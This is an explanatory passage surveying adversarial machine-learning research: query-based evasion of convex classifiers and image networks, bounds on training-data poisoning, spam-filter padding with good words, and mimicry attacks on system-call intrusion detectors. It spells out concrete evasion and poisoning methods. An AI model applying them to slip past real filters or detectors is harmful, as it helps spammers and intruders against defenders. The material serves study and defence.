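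On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable, suggested sending them in parallel, and concluded that the algorithms were practical. That seems generous, because at one email per second the median attack on the naive Bayes filter with the full dictionary takes three days and the longest about 75 days, and the filter must not change during the attack. A list of 1,000 words reduces the median to about seven hours. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they used far fewer queries in their companion study of good word attacks.

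### From linear to convex

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a much larger family of classifiers, those for which either the blocked inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. Both regions are convex for a linear classifier. For an anomaly detector that accepts anything within a certain distance of typical traffic, the accepted region is a ball.

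Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features estimates every weight to reconstruct the whole boundary. This would be a poor strategy for an arbitrary convex region, because mapping its boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that evasion requires less. After some queries, many different classifiers are still consistent with the answers, but the attacker needs only one input that all of them would accept and that is nearly optimal for the attacker under each.

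When the blocked region is convex and the cost is linear, an attacker with D features to vary needs at most 2D queries to learn whether the classifier accepts any input that costs C or less. With two features, the inputs that cost exactly C form a diamond around his ideal input. Each of the four corners changes just one feature, up or down, so with D features there are 2D corners. If the classifier blocks all of them, it also blocks everything in between, because the blocked region is convex, and no accepted input costs C or less. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion at cost C. In either case, he then tries another cost between the highest he has ruled out and the lowest he has achieved.

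Suppose there are 1,000 features and the attacker knows that the minimal cost lies between 1 and 1,000. In each round he tests the geometric mean of his two bounds, which reduces the ratio between them to its square root. The ratio falls from 1,000 to about 32, then 5.6, then 2.4. After seven rounds it is below 1.1, so he is within 10% of the minimum. At 2,000 corners per round, this takes at most 14,000 queries. He usually needs fewer, because he can stop a round at the first accepted corner and drop every direction the classifier has just blocked at that cost.

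Nelson and colleagues also gave a variant that searches one direction for several steps before checking the others. If L is the number of rounds, its worst-case number of queries grows with √L · D instead of L · D. In the example, their exact bound for the variant is 14,007, so it doesn't help until L is larger. They also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, here 1,000, so the simple search is already fairly close to the best possible.

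The attack is much harder when the accepted region is the convex one, as in the anomaly detector. The accepted input closest to the attacker's original may then lie between corners, so testing the corners can't rule it out. Nelson and colleagues used a method by Bertsimas and Vempala that samples points by a random walk through the accepted region. If none is close enough to the original, the attacker cuts the region through the middle of the samples, discards the side that can't contain a closer input, and samples again. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, D, but it grows roughly as D⁵. For 1,000 features this is about 10¹⁵ queries, which would take some 30 years at a million per second. A better algorithm may exist, but this one is impractical against a detector with many features.

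### Costs for which no efficient method exists

The linear cost adds up the changes to all features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, considered a more general family:

A(x) = (Σ cᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here cᵢ is the weight of feature i. With p = 1, this is the linear cost. With p = 2 and equal weights, it is straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, only the largest single change counts.

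| Cost | Blocked region convex | Accepted region convex |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | Polynomial | Generally hard, no efficient method given |
| p = 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial, with a randomised method |
| p above 1 | Exponential if the attacker demands high accuracy | Polynomial, with a randomised method |
| p = 2 | Exponential for any fixed accuracy | Polynomial, with a randomised method |

Only the linear cost is known to allow an efficient search in both cases at every level of accuracy. For p = 2 and a convex blocked region, Nelson and colleagues proved that any method that guarantees a cost within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum needs, in the worst case, at least

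[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. The inputs at a given straight-line distance form a sphere, which has no corners. The attacker can rule out only what lies between the points he has seen blocked, and he needs exponentially many points to fill out a sphere in many dimensions. A cheap accepted input could be hiding in any gap.

With 1,000 features and a tolerance of twice the minimum (ε = 1), the bound is (4/3)⁴⁹⁹, or about 10⁶² queries. If the attacker accepts ten times the minimum, the bound falls to about 150, which rules out very little. If he accepts √D times the minimum, about 32 times here, the corner search is efficient again. The bound also describes the worst case for the attacker within the family of classifiers. For a particular classifier, he may well find a small change that evades it without being able to prove that no smaller change would.

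Nelson and colleagues hoped that such lower bounds could provide "significant evidence of effective security". But the bounds concern near-optimal evasion, which a real attacker may not need. A spammer whose smallest possible disguise takes 10 words may accept one that takes 30, as long as the message still brings in sales.

### Obstacles outside the model

The hope about lower bounds comes from a list of open problems in *Classifier Evasion*, which Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues published in 2011. The list also covers what the theory leaves out. The algorithms query points in feature space, but a mail server accepts only emails. An attacker who wants to test a combination of feature values must construct a real object that has them. Several emails can share the same list of words, and some combinations of values correspond to no object. For example, a program file can't contain 500 functions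 and be zero bytes long. A changed program must also still run. Lowd and Meek had set this problem aside as specific to each application.

Large numbers of queries use up resources and arouse suspicion, so attackers open several accounts or slow down their probing. The corner search is particularly conspicuous because every query is a variation on the message the attacker wants to send. An attacker may also get noisy answers or know only some of the features.

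The theory assumes a fixed classifier, but many filters retrain. Nelson and colleagues left open whether an attacker could mislead a filter that learns from the attacker's queries and evade it at the same time. They also didn't know whether a classifier that answers partly at random is provably harder to evade.

Some real attackers have advantages that the theoretical model does not include. An attacker who sees a linear classifier's numerical score can work out all its weights from D + 1 queries, and one with similar training data can practise on a surrogate classifier without sending any queries.

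### Later query attacks on neural networks

Neural networks generally fall outside the convex-inducing family, so none of these guarantees apply to them, but researchers still attacked them with queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the network returns. It starts from an image that the network already mislabels and takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping only the steps that leave the image mislabelled. The final changes to the original image were about as small as those found by attacks that use the network's gradients.

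According to *BO-DBA* (2021), the Boundary Attack needs millions of queries to match the best attacks that have full knowledge of the model. Later methods used queries more carefully. HopSkipJump estimates which way the boundary faces before taking a step, and QEBA makes that estimate in a space with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) considered budgets below 1,000 queries, which it described as a first for attacks that see only labels, and *DeltaBound Attack* (2022) worked within a similar limit.

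A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, so 1,000 queries is less than one per feature. This is compatible with the lower bounds of 2010 because these attacks don't guarantee a result near the minimum. Using fewer queries lowers the quality of the result. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found that less visible changes generally take more queries.

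*ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries for the halving search. The attacker compares two directions of change by trying both at the same distance, without locating the boundary along each. If only one fools the network, that direction is better. The corner search of 2010 discarded directions in much the same way, although there convexity guaranteed that the discarded ones were worse.

An attacker can also query an image classifier at almost any point in feature space, because any grid of permitted pixel values is an image. Someone attacking a malware detector has to produce a working program for each query.

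## Theory of poisoning: how much bad training data a learner can tolerate

Theorists measure an evasion attacker's effort by the number of queries, and a poisoning attacker's usually by the contamination rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. They studied contamination well before there were learning spam filters. Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning from maliciously corrupted examples in 1985. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, then worked out how much corruption any learning procedure could tolerate. They presented the work at a conference in 1988 and published the full version in 1993. They had careless teachers and faulty transmission equipment in mind as much as enemies, and they assumed the worst case because such errors need not follow any convenient pattern.

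### Probably approximately correct learning

Kearns and Li used Valiant's definition of successful learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives random examples of an unknown rule, such as which messages are spam, and must produce a classifier whose error rate on new examples from the same source is below a target ε. Because a random sample can be misleading, the learner is allowed to fail with a small probability δ. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, each training run must have at least a 95% chance of producing a classifier that errs on less than 10% of new examples. The learner must meet this standard for every rule in a given class and every distribution of examples, which is much more demanding than doing well on one collection of email.

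In the malicious version, each example comes from an adversary with probability β. The adversary can choose any example at all, knows the true rule and the current state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below ε if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

The limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, for ε = 10%, and just under 1% for ε = 1%. More training data or a better algorithm can't raise the limit. The proof requires only a mild condition on the class of rules, and every class that Kearns and Li studied meets it.

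### Why the limit holds

The proof describes two situations in which the learner sees the same data but would have to give different answers. Suppose a filter has to deal with newsletters and invoices, and all other mail is easy to classify. Either newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, or the other way round. The kind that is spam makes up 10% of honest spam, and the other kind makes up 10% of honest legitimate mail. These are the training messages labelled as spam:

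| Kind of message | If newsletters are spam | If invoices are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Easy spam | 900 honest | 900 honest |
| Newsletters | 100 honest | 100 from the attacker |
| Invoices | 100 from the attacker | 100 honest |

The attacker does the same with the messages labelled legitimate. He controls 100 of every 1,100 examples, or 9.1%, and the training data look identical in both situations. A filter that blocks newsletters and passes invoices makes no errors in the first situation, but in the second it misclassifies 10% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail. No filter keeps its error rates below 10% in both situations, so the learner can only guess. In general, the attacker succeeds once his share β equals the honest share of the confusing examples, (1 − β) · ε. Solving for β gives the formula above.

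Random mistakes do far less harm. Kearns and Li contrasted their result with one by Angluin and Laird, who had shown that some classes of rules can still be learned efficiently even if almost half of all labels are randomly wrong. Random errors affect newsletters and easy spam at the same rate, so most messages of each kind still have the correct label. The attacker instead concentrates all his errors on the few messages where they can create a tie.

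### Above and below the limit

Kearns and Li also showed that a learner choosing from a finite number of rules can tolerate any contamination rate below ε/4, or 2.5% for a target error rate of 10%, if it has enough examples and finds a rule that disagrees with few of them. However, checking every rule may take impractically long. For rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", they proved that getting close to the limit efficiently is at least as hard as improving on the best known approximation for set cover, a standard hard problem in computer science.

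The learner also needs more data as contamination approaches the limit. In *Sample-Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) proved that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as ε/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the contamination rate and the limit. Halving that distance roughly quadruples this lower bound.

Learners that see only one kind of example tolerate much less bad data. For rules that require all their conditions to hold, with n yes-or-no features and a target error rate of ε, Kearns and Li showed that the limit is below ε/(n − 1) if the permitted chance of failure is small enough. With 101 features and a target error rate of 10%, that is 0.1%. Anomaly detectors typically learn from normal traffic alone, so this result should concern their designers, although the theorem does not cover every such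 detector.

The main limit applies to all learners, but a particular learner may fail well below it, as SpamBayes did with 1% of its training data poisoned. A particular filter may also tolerate more than 9.1%, because the proof assumes a mix of honest mail that suits the attacker. If newsletters and invoices made up only 1% of each class, confusing them would lower the filter's accuracy by only one percentage point. Barreno and colleagues added that some learning systems don't fit the PAC model.

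The limit also concerns the overall error rate, but an attacker may care about a single message. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) considered an adversary who can replace each training example with probability p, but only with correctly labelled examples. Two of the three researchers had already shown that such an adversary can make an error on one chosen test input more likely.

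### The mean and the median

Robust statistics offers another approach to bad data. Statisticians assume that most of the data come from a known kind of source and a small fraction from an unknown source, which they treat as an adversary in order to limit its effect. Barreno and colleagues recommended two measures from this field for comparing learning procedures.

The breakdown point is the share of bad data an attacker needs to move a result any distance. Suppose a monitor records 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 connections on five days. The mean and the median are both 12. If an attacker changes the last value to 1,000,000, the mean jumps to about 200,009, but the median is still 12. One bad value can move the mean any distance, however many good ones there are, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. The attacker must corrupt about half the data to do the same to the median, so its breakdown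 point is 50%.

The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a point x:

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T(P with a share t of the data moved to x) − T(P)] / t

Here P is the distribution of the honest data and T is the quantity calculated from it. If T is the mean and its honest value is μ, contamination changes it to (1 − t)μ + tx. The influence is therefore x − μ, which grows without limit as x becomes more extreme. For the median, all values above it have the same influence, however high they are.

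Small attacks can still do harm when an estimator has a high breakdown point, because the attacker may not need to move the estimate very far. If 10% of the data are bad and all of them are very high, the median can't go to infinity, but it moves to about the 56th percentile of the honest data. At 40% it moves to about the 83rd.

These measures also apply to classifiers. Barreno and colleagues cited work by Christmann and Steinwart (2004) suggesting that some common training methods have a bounded influence function when they include a suitable penalty on complicated classifiers. But they warned that making an algorithm more robust to the worst case generally makes it less effective on average.

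### Dragging an anomaly detector towards an attack

Many anomaly detectors nevertheless relied on a mean. The simplest treats each input as a point in feature space and accepts it if it lies within a radius R of the mean of past data. Blaine Nelson began studying this design after helping to build a system that monitored outgoing email to find virus-infected computers. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recalled that the team had never considered whether its training data might be contaminated. He chose the simple detector because he could analyse it exactly, and he and Joseph published a bound on the attacker's effort in 2006.

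Their detector adds each accepted point to its training data and recomputes the mean. It never discards data, and R stays fixed. Because it doesn't learn from rejected points, the attacker can't ruin the mean with one enormous value and has to move it gradually towards the attack he wants accepted. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gave a short proof of how long this takes.

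1. The detector starts with n points. The attacker inserts a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of his planned attack. It lies at distance R from the mean, so the mean moves by R/(n + 1).
2. The accepted region has now moved too. He inserts another point at its new edge, but there is one more old point to outweigh, so the mean moves by only R/(n + 2).
3. After i points, the mean has moved by 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) radii. This sum is at most ln(1 + i/n).
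4. To move the mean by D radii, he therefore needs at least n · (e^D − 1) points, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718.

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the mean by one radius and about 19,100 to move it by three. The number grows exponentially because the attacker's earlier points also count toward the mean, so each new point moves it less. For each further radius, the total amount of data must grow by a factor of 2.718.

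This bound assumes a very powerful attacker, who knows the exact state of the detector and supplies all the data once the attack begins. A real attacker's points would usually be mixed with honest traffic, so the attacker would need more of them. The bound also assumes that the detector retrains after every point. If it retrains in batches, all the points in a batch must lie within the old region, so the mean moves by less than one radius each time. Moving it by three radii then takes at least four rounds of retraining, however many points the attacker sends.

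Attackers can do harm even without seeing the training data or knowing any parameter of its distribution. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016) gives simple attacks of this kind that provably limit how well a learner can do.

### When old data expire

Kloft and Laskov pointed out that a detector that keeps all its data can hardly adjust to legitimate changes in traffic. They analysed detectors with a fixed memory of n points, in which each new point replaces an old one. Under their "average-out" rule, the detector in effect removes a point located at the current mean:

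new mean = old mean + (new point − old mean) / n

The divisor is now always n. Each of the attacker's points moves the mean by R/n, so he needs only n · D points to move it by D radii.

| Distance to move the mean | Points needed if the detector keeps everything (n = 1,000) | Points needed under average-out (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
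| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

In return, the detector adapts faster when honest traffic changes. Suppose the change is permanent but small enough that the detector still accepts the new traffic. Under average-out with n = 1,000, the mean moves 90% of the way to its new position after about 2,300 new points. A detector that keeps every point needs 9,000 if it starts with 1,000, and nine million if it starts with a million. Kloft and Laskov suggested a large memory as a compromise. Doubling n doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but the detector also takes twice as long to follow an honest change.

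Choosing a different point to discard did not solve the problem. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov considered removing the oldest point no safer. They had some hope that removing the new point's nearest neighbour would work better, because it preserves the variety of the stored data. But in simulations with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 features, the attack still progressed at a steady rate. With many features, this rule was less secure than average-out.

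They also tested the nearest-neighbour rule on real web requests recorded at a German research institute, using 20 kinds of attack from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. The detector held 250 requests, and the attacker never had to insert more than 35% of that number, about 88, before it accepted his attack. The experimenters built the inserted requests by joining pieces of ordinary ones and putting the result in a part of the request that web servers are supposed to ignore. This made the requests long, which might attract attention.

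The real attacks lay close to normal traffic, typically only 0.06 to 0.18 radii from the edge of the accepted region in another experiment with 1,000 training requests. Keeping all the data hardly helps at such distances, as the first row of the table shows. The exponential bound is therefore reassuring only for attacks that look very different from normal traffic.

### An attacker with a share of the traffic

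Kloft and Laskov obtained a much better result for the defender by assuming that the attacker controls only a fraction ν of incoming traffic. Under average-out, his points push the mean outwards at an average rate of ν/n radii per new point. Honest points pull it back at a rate of (1 − ν) · D/n, which increases as the mean moves further from its original position. The two balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

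On average, the attacker can't move the mean further than this, however long he continues, and random variation around the average is small when the memory is large. With 5% of the traffic he can move it at most about 0.053 radii, and with 10% about 0.11. To move the mean by D radii, he needs a share of at least D/(1 + D). This limit has the same form as Kearns and Li's because it also comes from balancing the attacker's share against an honest one.

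The 20 web attacks required the attacker to generate between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For the attack that needed 15.2%, a simulated attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%, so the formula was accurate in that case. Kloft and Laskov thought generating so much traffic would be very expensive on a popular site, but on a site with 100 honest requests a day, 18 requests from the attacker would be enough.

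The balance argument assumes that the detector goes on accepting all honest points. In practice, moving the accepted region far enough would exclude some of them, leaving the attacker with a larger share of what the detector learns from. Kloft and Laskov therefore proposed monitoring the false positive rate. If it exceeds a threshold α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. The limit on the average movement then becomes

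D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. An attacker who can't get his exploit accepted might still trigger the safeguard to stop the detector from adapting.

Kloft and Laskov argued that experiments alone cannot establish security, because security depends on what an attacker could do, not on what happens on average. A proof can cover every strategy the attacker could use, but a defender still has to check its assumptions. For example, if honest traffic falls by 70% at night and the attacker's traffic stays constant, the attacker's share rises from 5% to about 15%. A detector with a short memory may then learn mostly from the night's traffic.

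### Later guarantees

Later theorists tried to obtain such guarantees for more useful learners in reasonable computing time. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) studied linear classifiers in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*. Their method repeatedly looks for directions in which the data are unusually spread out and removes the outliers. For one family of well-behaved distributions, they gave an efficient algorithm that tolerates adversarial labels at a rate of roughly ε³, where ε is the target error, ignoring constants and a logarithm. Earlier methods had tolerated a rate proportional to ε, but their running time grew exponentially as ε shrank.

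Work on robust estimation since 2016 uses similar ideas, much of it for data with many features. Taking the median of each feature separately is not enough for such data, because a small error in each of 10,000 features can add up to a distance 100 times as large. The newer methods look for contamination that is visible only across many features together.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) studied what a learner can do when a large part of the data is arbitrary. If most of the data may be bad, an attacker can fabricate several datasets that each look as plausible as the honest one, and no method can reliably choose between them. They therefore let the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. Someone with a little trustworthy data could then pick the accurate one.

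Other researchers developed certified defences, which come with a proven limit on the damage from any attack of a stated size. One simple construction splits the training data into 101 parts, assigning each example by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, then trains a separate classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote. Each example an attacker inserts can affect only one part and therefore only one vote. If the classifiers label a message spam by 80 votes to 21, the attacker needs at least 30 inserted examples to change the result. This guarantee holds however the attacker designs the examples, but each classifier has to learn from about a hundredth of the data.

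## Laboratory experiments on evading spam filters and intrusion detectors

In the early 2000s, people who made spam filters disagreed about whether spammers could get mail through by padding it with harmless words. Graham argued in 2002 that the most useful words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differed from person to person and that spammers could not find them out. Vendors tended to make claims that favored their own products. In a 2006 article for Virus Bulletin, the programmer John Graham-Cumming noted that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that padding worked against Bayesian ones. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed it had little effect. Experiments in 2004 and 2005 showed that adding random words usually achieves little, but that a spammer who learns which words a filter associates with legitimate mail may need to add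 only a few dozen of them.

### Two attacks on POPFile

Graham-Cumming had written POPFile, a free naive Bayes filter, and described two attacks on it at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, using no information about what the filter had learned. POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages.

His second attack used feedback. He sent the same message 10,000 times to a single user, adding different random words each time. The copies contained a web bug, an image stored on the sender's server. A mail program fetches the image when it displays the message, so the sender learns that that copy got through. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the successful copies. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quoted a BBC report that called this the "evil" filter. Using this filter,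 he found a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

He considered the attack impractical. It took 10,000 messages to reach one person, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images gives the spammer no feedback of this kind.

In an online discussion a few weeks later, another programmer suggested that it would take less work to collect words from web pages and posts that mention the recipient's address. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied in *spam classification breaker* that he had tried this too. It was less effective, but about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address were "pure ham". Spammers already searched such pages for addresses, so they could have collected the words at the same time. Graham's argument therefore seems too optimistic for people who write a lot in public, although Graham-Cumming reported results only for himself.

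### Random words and common words

Later that year, Wittel and Wu tested padding on SpamBayes and another free filter, CRM114, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They used 3,000 spam messages from one public collection and 3,000 legitimate messages from another. They trained SpamBayes on all of them and CRM114 only on those it had misclassified, as its documentation recommended.

Wittel and Wu simulated a spammer who knew nothing about either filter's weights and received no feedback. They started with a very short advertisement for anti-spyware software, which both filters recognised as spam, and added between 10 and 400 words. They created 1,000 versions for each number of added words, drawing them either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words from which they had removed some typical spam words.

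CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can label a message "unsure" as well as spam or ham, gave these results for each 1,000 versions:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

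Wittel and Wu concluded that the spammer needed only about a quarter as many words if he chose common ones. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped a little, but 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed as legitimate mail. With CRM114, common words made the advertisement look more like spam. Wittel and Wu suspected that some of the new word sequences resembled ones CRM114 had learned from spam.

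The success of dictionary words against SpamBayes contradicted Graham-Cumming's result. Wittel and Wu thought the filters' training mail or scoring methods might explain the difference. The test messages also had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily, so SpamBayes had less evidence than usual.

SpamBayes developers were puzzled as well. One pointed out that common words should be roughly neutral and that SpamBayes mostly ignores neutral words. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, wrote that Wittel and Wu had apparently trained the filter on every message, which he did not think was a good method. Another possible explanation is that their spam and ham came from different collections, and the filter learned differences between the collections that had nothing to do with spam.

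The next day Meyer repeated the test with a similar set of messages, and SpamBayes did worse against small amounts of padding. With 50 common words added, it labelled 319 of 1,000 versions as ham, compared with none in Wittel and Wu's test. With 100 words, it labelled 781 as ham. But his filter gave the unpadded advertisement a spam score of only 0.93, compared with 1.0 in the original test, so the padding had less evidence to offset. The rerun confirmed that SpamBayes was vulnerable to common words under these conditions, but both tests used one short advertisement and a few thousand public messages.

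### Good words and why a few are enough

Lowd and Meek's 2005 study of good word attacks used much more data. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on the 500,000 Hotmail messages mentioned earlier and tested them on 10,000 later messages sent to different users.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median spam message blocked by each filter scored 1 point above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would then get about half of the blocked spam through. The strongest innocent word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13, so eight words of that strength would be enough. The strongest in the maximum entropy filter had a weight of −0.63, so two would be enough. The average innocent word had a weight of about −0.02 in both filters, so a spammer would need more than 40 of those.

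A few words are enough because, as in the five-word filter, strong evidence of legitimate mail cancels strong evidence of spam. Graham-Cumming had said that a naive filter accepts a "hammy" word wherever it appears.

A spammer without feedback has to guess which words are strong. Lowd and Meek simulated three ways of guessing:

- Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Many spammers were already padding their mail with random words, so such words had become weak evidence of spam.
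- The most frequent words in news articles, general English or online discussions helped slightly. The spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words.
- Words that were frequent in one of those sources but rare in a public archive of spam worked much better. In the best case, 112 were enough for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter.

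News articles were the best source of words against the naive Bayes filter, where the attack took 112 words, but the worst against the maximum entropy filter, where it took 735. A spammer without feedback would not know which list to use, so he would probably need more words than in the best cases.

An attacker who can see whether the filter blocks his messages can test individual words. He first takes a legitimate message and a spam message and changes one into the other word by word until the label flips. This gives him a message that the filter only just blocks. He then adds candidate words to it one at a time, and if the filter accepts the result, the word is a good one. To find the strongest good words, he also adds a suspicious word to the message. Only good words that outweigh it get the message through, and he can narrow his list by trying different suspicious words.

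| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Feedback, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Feedback, strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when it wasn't under attack, but it was far easier to evade for attackers who got feedback from it. Training it to use smaller weights increased the number of words the attacks needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

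Sending the queries is more worthwhile when the filter protects many people. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages through, but considered even 10,000 possibly too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Wittel and Wu had similarly suggested that Graham-Cumming's second attack might be worthwhile against a large group of people sharing one filter.

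### What happened when the filters retrained

Lowd and Meek also tested whether retraining could stop the attack. The simulated spammer had a list of 1,000 good words and added them to each message one at a time until the message got through. If 100 words weren't enough, he sent the original message. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before when he used the first good words he had found, and 87% less when he used the strongest ones. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less in either case.

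They then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam had been altered by the same attack. They duplicated these messages to give them more influence alongside the 500,000 older ones. On fresh spam padded from the same lists, the retrained filters blocked within 1.4% of what the original filters had blocked without any attack.

This is an impressive recovery, but the simulated spammer kept using the same words after the filter had learned them. A real spammer could look for new words, and the filter would be vulnerable again until its next retraining. The experiment also gave the filter thousands of correctly labelled examples of the attack before testing it again. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the outcome depends on whether the spammer or the filter adapts faster, and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter.

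### How realistic the spam tests were

One advantage of padding as a laboratory attack is that it leaves the spam's advertisement intact. Wittel and Wu ran their altered messages, which were actual emails, through complete filtering programs. Recipients might notice a long list of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek suggested that a spammer could instead use paragraphs from the web that contain many words typical of legitimate email.

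Lowd and Meek's filters were research models that ran without the other checks a mail service might use. The attacks with feedback also assumed reliable feedback from a filter that did not change. A spammer with an account at a large provider might get such feedback, but would be unlikely to get it from a stranger's personal filter once web bugs are disabled. The figures for attacks without feedback are therefore more relevant to personal filters.

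None of these experiments measured how well misspellings such as "vi@gra" work, and Lowd and Meek left the question for later research. Wittel and Wu, like Graham, thought that such misspellings mostly help a statistical filter recognize spam.

A result for one naive Bayes filter may not apply to another that counts words differently. SpamBayes recorded only whether a word occurred in a message, but POPFile counted every repetition, which gave an attacker more influence because he could make a single word count many times. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed that spammers could exploit this to get spam delivered.

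### Window length in intrusion detectors

Researchers also tested evasion on intrusion detectors. Many of these detectors monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. An intruder who takes over a program usually makes it issue an unusual series of calls. Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues at the University of New Mexico developed a detector, later called stide, that records every short sequence of calls a program makes during normal use. It then checks every sequence of the same length in new calls and reports any it has not recorded.

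Suppose a program normally makes the calls A, B, C, D, B, E. With a window of two, the detector records AB, BC, CD, DB and BE. An intruder who makes the calls A, B, E raises no alarm, because AB and BE are both on that list. With a window of three, the detector records ABC, BCD, CDB and DBE, so it reports the intruder's ABE.

Forrest's group had found that stide needed a window of at least six calls to detect every intrusion in their data, but nobody knew why. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) traced the number to one recorded intrusion. They defined a minimal foreign sequence as one that never occurs in the training data although all its shorter parts do, like ABE above. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine events into artificial data and ran stide with window lengths from two to fifteen. Stide detected a sequence only if the window was at least as long as the sequence.

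Tan and Maxion then examined the New Mexico data. In the intrusion that had required a window of six, the shortest minimal foreign sequence was six calls long. In every other intrusion they listed, the shortest was two. The standard setting of a well-known detector therefore depended on a single recording. Without it, a window of two would have been enough, and another research group had found that two worked on its data. Tan and Maxion also warned that they could not be sure the attack had caused the six-call sequence, which might have been harmless behaviour missing from the training data.

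Another detector, which estimated the probability of each event from the events before it, found all the inserted sequences even with short windows. It could respond to the rare shorter sequences within them, whereas stide treats a sequence seen once in training the same as one seen a thousand times.

A longer window can also cause more false alarms. Tan and Maxion thought an unnecessarily long window would use more computing power without affecting accuracy, but their artificial test data contained only very common sequences apart from the inserted ones. Real programs sometimes do harmless things that the training data don't include. Any new sequence of three calls is still new when the window is extended to six, and the longer window can contain other combinations missing from the training data, so extending the window can't reduce false alarms.

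### Mimicry attacks

An attacker may also be able to add calls to his attack so that even a long window doesn't help. Suppose the program normally makes calls A, B, C, D, B, E, and the attack needs only A, B and E, in that order. He can insert C, D and another B before E, choosing versions of these calls that have no effect, so that the whole sequence matches the normal one. The attack can still cause harm because such detectors typically record only the type of call and ignore details such as which file it opens.

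Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, developed a systematic way to look for such sequences. Let A be the set of all sequences of calls the detector accepts, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal, including versions padded with ineffective calls. A mimicry attack exists if and only if

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

which means that at least one sequence belongs to both sets. Each set can contain infinitely many sequences, but a finite-state machine, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, can describe either one. A computer can combine the two machines and search for a path that satisfies both. Wagner and Soto's searches took less than a second.

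Wagner and Soto tested pH, a detector related to stide that raises an alarm and also slows down the suspicious program. They trained it for two days on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads. The simulated attacker knew how pH worked and what it had learned, and could take control of the server without making any unusual system calls. Wagner and Soto argued that an attacker could plausibly have this knowledge because the workings of popular software become public and similarly configured machines have similar normal behaviour.

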